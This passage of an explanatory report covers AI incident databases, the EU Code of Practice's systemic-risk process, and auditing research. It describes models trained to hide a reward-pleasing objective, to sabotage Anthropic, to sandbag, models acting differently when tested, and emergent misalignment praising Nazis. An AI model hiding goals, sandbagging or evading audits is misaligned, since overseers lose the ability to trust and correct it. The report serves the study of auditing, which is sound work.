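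News coverage can also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Journalists are more likely to report a new kind of failure than the hundredth case of a familiar one, so a news-based database may contain too many types that appear only once. The first bias is probably stronger for slow, scattered harms, and the second for dramatic ones.

The estimate also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. Nobody could have used a 2024 database to predict how often AI agents would break into other companies' computers in 2026, because hardly anyone was running agents that could do it. Neither the AIID nor the OECD seems to publish a Good–Turing estimate. One would be simple to calculate, but a low figure could easily give false reassurance.

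### What voluntary records can catch

Voluntary records can cover almost any hazard, since no law limits what people may submit. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts reports of anything that somebody thinks made a flight less safe. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is nearly as open, but somebody must first suspect that AI was involved.

Reports to ASRS can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt, and a report in the autumn of 1974 might have saved Flight 514. The AI databases mostly repeat what journalists have already found. For driverless cars, the average gap between an incident and the reports about it was 170 days, although a few very late articles account for much of that average. The delay model that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median gap of about 17 days.

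NASA knows whom to alert when an aviation chart is wrong. The AI databases have no similar arrangement with developers, so they have influence mainly through research and publicity. A company may withdraw a system after bad press, but it would probably have faced the same press without the database.

Volunteers do much of the work for the AIID, while ASRS needs paid experts. ASRS received 408 reports per working day in 2023. If two analysts each spent ten minutes on every report, the first screening alone would take 17 full-time staff. An AI version would need people who understood medicine, finance and software as well as AI, and it would compete with AI companies to hire many of them. Another drawback of the aviation model is that immunity lets some careless pilots escape a penalty by filing a report.

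## Looking for unlisted failures before release

Incident reports describe failures and near misses that have already happened. A developer can also search a new model for faults before releasing it, without knowing in advance what they are. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms tied to those models' advanced abilities. Researchers have also started to measure how well such searches work, usually by planting a fault in a model and asking someone else to find it.

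### The European duty to search

Article 55 of the AI Act contains little detail on how to find a systemic risk. The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a set process to look for other risks.

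1. The developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on sources such as research papers, incident databases, expert interviews and near misses involving similar models.
2. It analyses each risk, for example how quickly the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and which of the model's abilities or tendencies might cause it.
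3. It decides which risks are systemic. Gardhouse and colleagues list the three criteria: the risk must be specific to highly advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.
4. It writes scenarios showing how each remaining risk could lead to harm.
5. It tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must reduce the risk before going ahead.

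The first step covers many kinds of risk. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health and risks from non-consensual intimate images, so signatories had to consider both kinds a year before the EU banned nudification apps.

The third step can then remove such risks. Older and smaller chatbots can flatter users too, so a developer could reasonably decide that flattery is not specific to advanced models and drop it from the list. This criterion keeps the Code focused on new dangers, but it can exclude an old danger that has become serious now that hundreds of millions of people use the product.

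The Code also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is the most direct legal encouragement to look for unlisted hazards in AI models, but developers do this testing as part of analysing a risk they have already identified. So testers studying cyberattacks may never have the kind of long, personal conversation in which a chatbot encourages a delusion.

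Sources disagree about what a developer gains by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET (2025), an American research centre, writes that regulators will presume that signatories comply with the AI Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that the Act gives this presumption only to companies that follow official technical standards, and adds that none exists yet for general-purpose models. The second reading fits the Act's wording better. Developers that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must still find another way to comply with Article 55.

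### What developers have added to the four risks

The public can see little of what these searches find. According to CSET, signatories have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only if a model could pose more risk than others on the EU market and publication is necessary to deal with that risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the full versions.

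There seems to be no public count of the risks that developers have identified beyond the four. Their published frameworks suggest that the number is small. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation only after the Code named it. The twelve frameworks that METR compared still left out harm to users' mental health, which the Code gives as an example, though developers may have assessed it in confidential reports.

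Outside researchers also tend to organise their work around the four named risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool that combines 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and sorts all the results under those four risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the list for barely mentioning fundamental rights. The four risks were meant as a minimum, but developers can most easily show progress on risks that already have benchmarks.

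The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, which let it demand documents, run its own tests and request changes. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to documents is not enough. Developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena wants a public classification of such choices. The decision to stop matters especially for unlisted hazards, because a developer that searched for a week and one that searched for three months could both report finding nothing.

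### Forecasting known dangers

For most of the risks they identify, signatories must also define capability levels, called tiers, and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

In 2026 the Commission and signatories discussed how to improve these forecasts. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission is considering combining forecasts from across the industry, including trends in computing power, algorithms and data. The group also discussed realistic scenarios for testing manipulation by chatbots and AI agents. At a meeting on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information from real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce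 discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

Combining forecasts is a good idea, since each developer knows little about its rivals' plans. But a developer can define tiers only for a danger it has already named. The forecasts might show when models will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, but they will not reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of. Their main use against surprises is that a forecast of rapid progress is a reason to test more widely.

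### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published an experiment testing whether auditors could find a fault that nobody had described to them. It involved reward models, which are AI models that score another model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of giving good answers.

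The researchers wrote fake documents about dozens of mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on these documents and then trained it to exploit most of the mistakes. The model also began to exploit some mistakes it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal this objective.

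Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. There were only four teams, so the result could partly reflect their skill, but it suggests that access matters a lot. The EU's Code says that evaluators should get access to internal activity and relevant training data "as appropriate", which leaves developers some room to refuse.

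The training data also contained documents describing the mistakes that the model exploited. An auditor looking for a fault that arose naturally might have no such clues.

### Automated auditors

Human audits are slow, and people who know the answer cannot repeat the experiment. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that do some of this work. One agent, given the same hidden-objective problem as the four teams, solved it in 13% of attempts. It often settled too early on one explanation. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this problem while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

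A second agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for any worrying behaviour, and found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted. Its broad search turned up many suspicious conversations, and a person had to read through them to find the real problems.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

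| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that makes the target continue varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that chooses the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
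| Chat, plus an attempt to make the target more honest by altering its internal activity | 22.3% |

The test is fairly generous in allowing ten guesses, because a real auditor would have to investigate all ten. But the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a current model would probably do better.

Extra information can also make the agent less successful. With ordinary chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but with the Petri transcripts it succeeded in only 37. It spent less time questioning the model itself and often followed up suspicions from the transcripts. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. In the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

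Petri starts from written scenarios, which act as a kind of hazard list, although the conversations that follow can go in unexpected directions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that its standard set concentrated on high-stakes sabotage. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Anthropic has since handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people will see the tool's results as neutral (Anthropic).

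Other experiments tested auditors on harmful intent and on hidden abilities. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent correctly separated three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two harmless ones. The agent's summaries and scores identified only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the few alarming ones. The European Medicines Agency had a similar problem when the total number of blood clots hid a rare and dangerous kind. The auditor found much of the evidence by reading conversations that had scored highly for "bizarre" behaviour. That category is useful for finding unlisted hazards because nobody has to specify the hazard in advance.

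These sabotaging models did not try to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) asked auditors which of five models were concealing their abilities. They judged only one model correctly at first, and two after getting more tools.

### Why planted faults are easier to find

A planted fault gives researchers something they lack in a real audit, which is the total number of faults to find. Software engineers have used this idea since the 1970s to estimate how many natural faults remain. If auditors find *k* of *m* planted faults, and also find *n* natural ones, the estimated total of natural faults is

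*N* ≈ *n* × *m* / *k*

Suppose auditors find seven of ten planted faults, or 70%, and 21 natural ones. The estimated number of natural faults is 21 × 10 / 7 = 30, which leaves nine undiscovered. This estimate is right only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If auditors find only 35% of natural faults, the estimate rises to 60, with 39 undiscovered.

Natural faults are probably harder to find than planted ones. In most of these experiments, the auditors knew that somebody had planted a fault, so they had a reason to keep searching after a day of normal answers. Auditors of a real system don't know whether there is a fault to find, and they usually face a release date. Somebody also had to think of each planted fault, whereas a natural fault may be one that nobody has thought of.

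Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short burst of narrow training, which can leave clear traces inside the model. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Some natural faults could still be easier to find than planted ones, because researchers often train models not to reveal the planted ones.

Auditors have found some oddities that arose naturally. Anthropic's agents noticed that long conversations between two copies of Claude 4 could drift into exchanges of gratitude and mystical language, which the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. This was apparently harmless. The expert testers' unease about the GPT-4o update is a better example, because that update had a serious fault.

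Recent models often suspect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, calls a key issue. A test that finds no failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, although *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that the size and direction of this effect vary between models.

### A failure found by accident

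In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a fault that no auditor had been looking for. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all programming tasks, in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice, praised Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

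*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The second comparison suggests that the problem was what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, rather than the faulty code itself.

According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they acquired in training. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, particularly the models' praise for Hitler and hostility to humans.

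This survey was informal, but the researchers answered before they knew the outcome, so hindsight could not bias their answers. Emergent misalignment is therefore one of the best-documented surprises in AI, although the known cases come from experiments and not from harm to the public.

The effect was easy to see with the right kind of question. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, about 60 questions give a 95% chance of seeing one, by the rule of three. The retrained GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, so about 14 would have been enough. But a company that retrains a model to write code would normally test its code, and has little obvious reason to ask for its opinion of humanity. This is a strong argument for some open-ended testing of every retrained model, even one retrained for a narrow purpose.

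Researchers have since produced the effect with other kinds of data and training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* cites a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misbehaviour limited to one task. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues, who found patterns of internal activity resembling a "misaligned persona" and could control the effect by changing them. If those patterns prove reliable, developers could monitor them and add this once unexpected failure to their routine tests.

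*Position* (2026) describes models trained on harmless examples of aesthetic or scatological preferences. Of their coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another study that used deliberately bad code. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differed, but it suggests that malicious training data may not be necessary to produce misalignment.

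*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended on apparently minor properties of the data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures eight behaviours separately, adds that researchers can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour, and that one overall rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours. After nearly two years of research, the effect is well established in some form, but its size and cause are still disputed, so a regulator who wanted to require a test for it would find it hard to set a pass mark.

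### What searching before release achieves

Open-ended testing can find almost any hazard that shows up in a model's behaviour. The legal duty is narrower, because the EU's Code excludes risks that are not specific to advanced models. Its drafters also assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. Tests before release are unlikely to reveal harms that depend on how people use a model over months.

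Searching is one of the few ways to detect a hazard before anyone is hurt. Results in the experiments ranged from a single agent solving its problem in 13% of attempts to a person and an agent together judging all five models correctly. These results apply only to planted faults, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of the share of natural faults that auditors find.

The response depends mainly on the developer. Signatories of the Code promise not to release models with unacceptable risks, but they set their own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Office can now challenge those criteria, if it has enough skilled people. The Code's lead drafters recommended in 2025 that the Office's AI safety unit grow to 100 staff.

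The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of a given risk. That is short compared with the roughly ten months the FDA takes to review a new drug, but long enough to frustrate a company racing its competitors. Automated searches take less work, though people still have to read the results.

False alarms could become the larger problem. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and an audit catches 95% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the audit would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 98, so about five alarms in six would be false. A developer that came to expect this might start to ignore the alarms.
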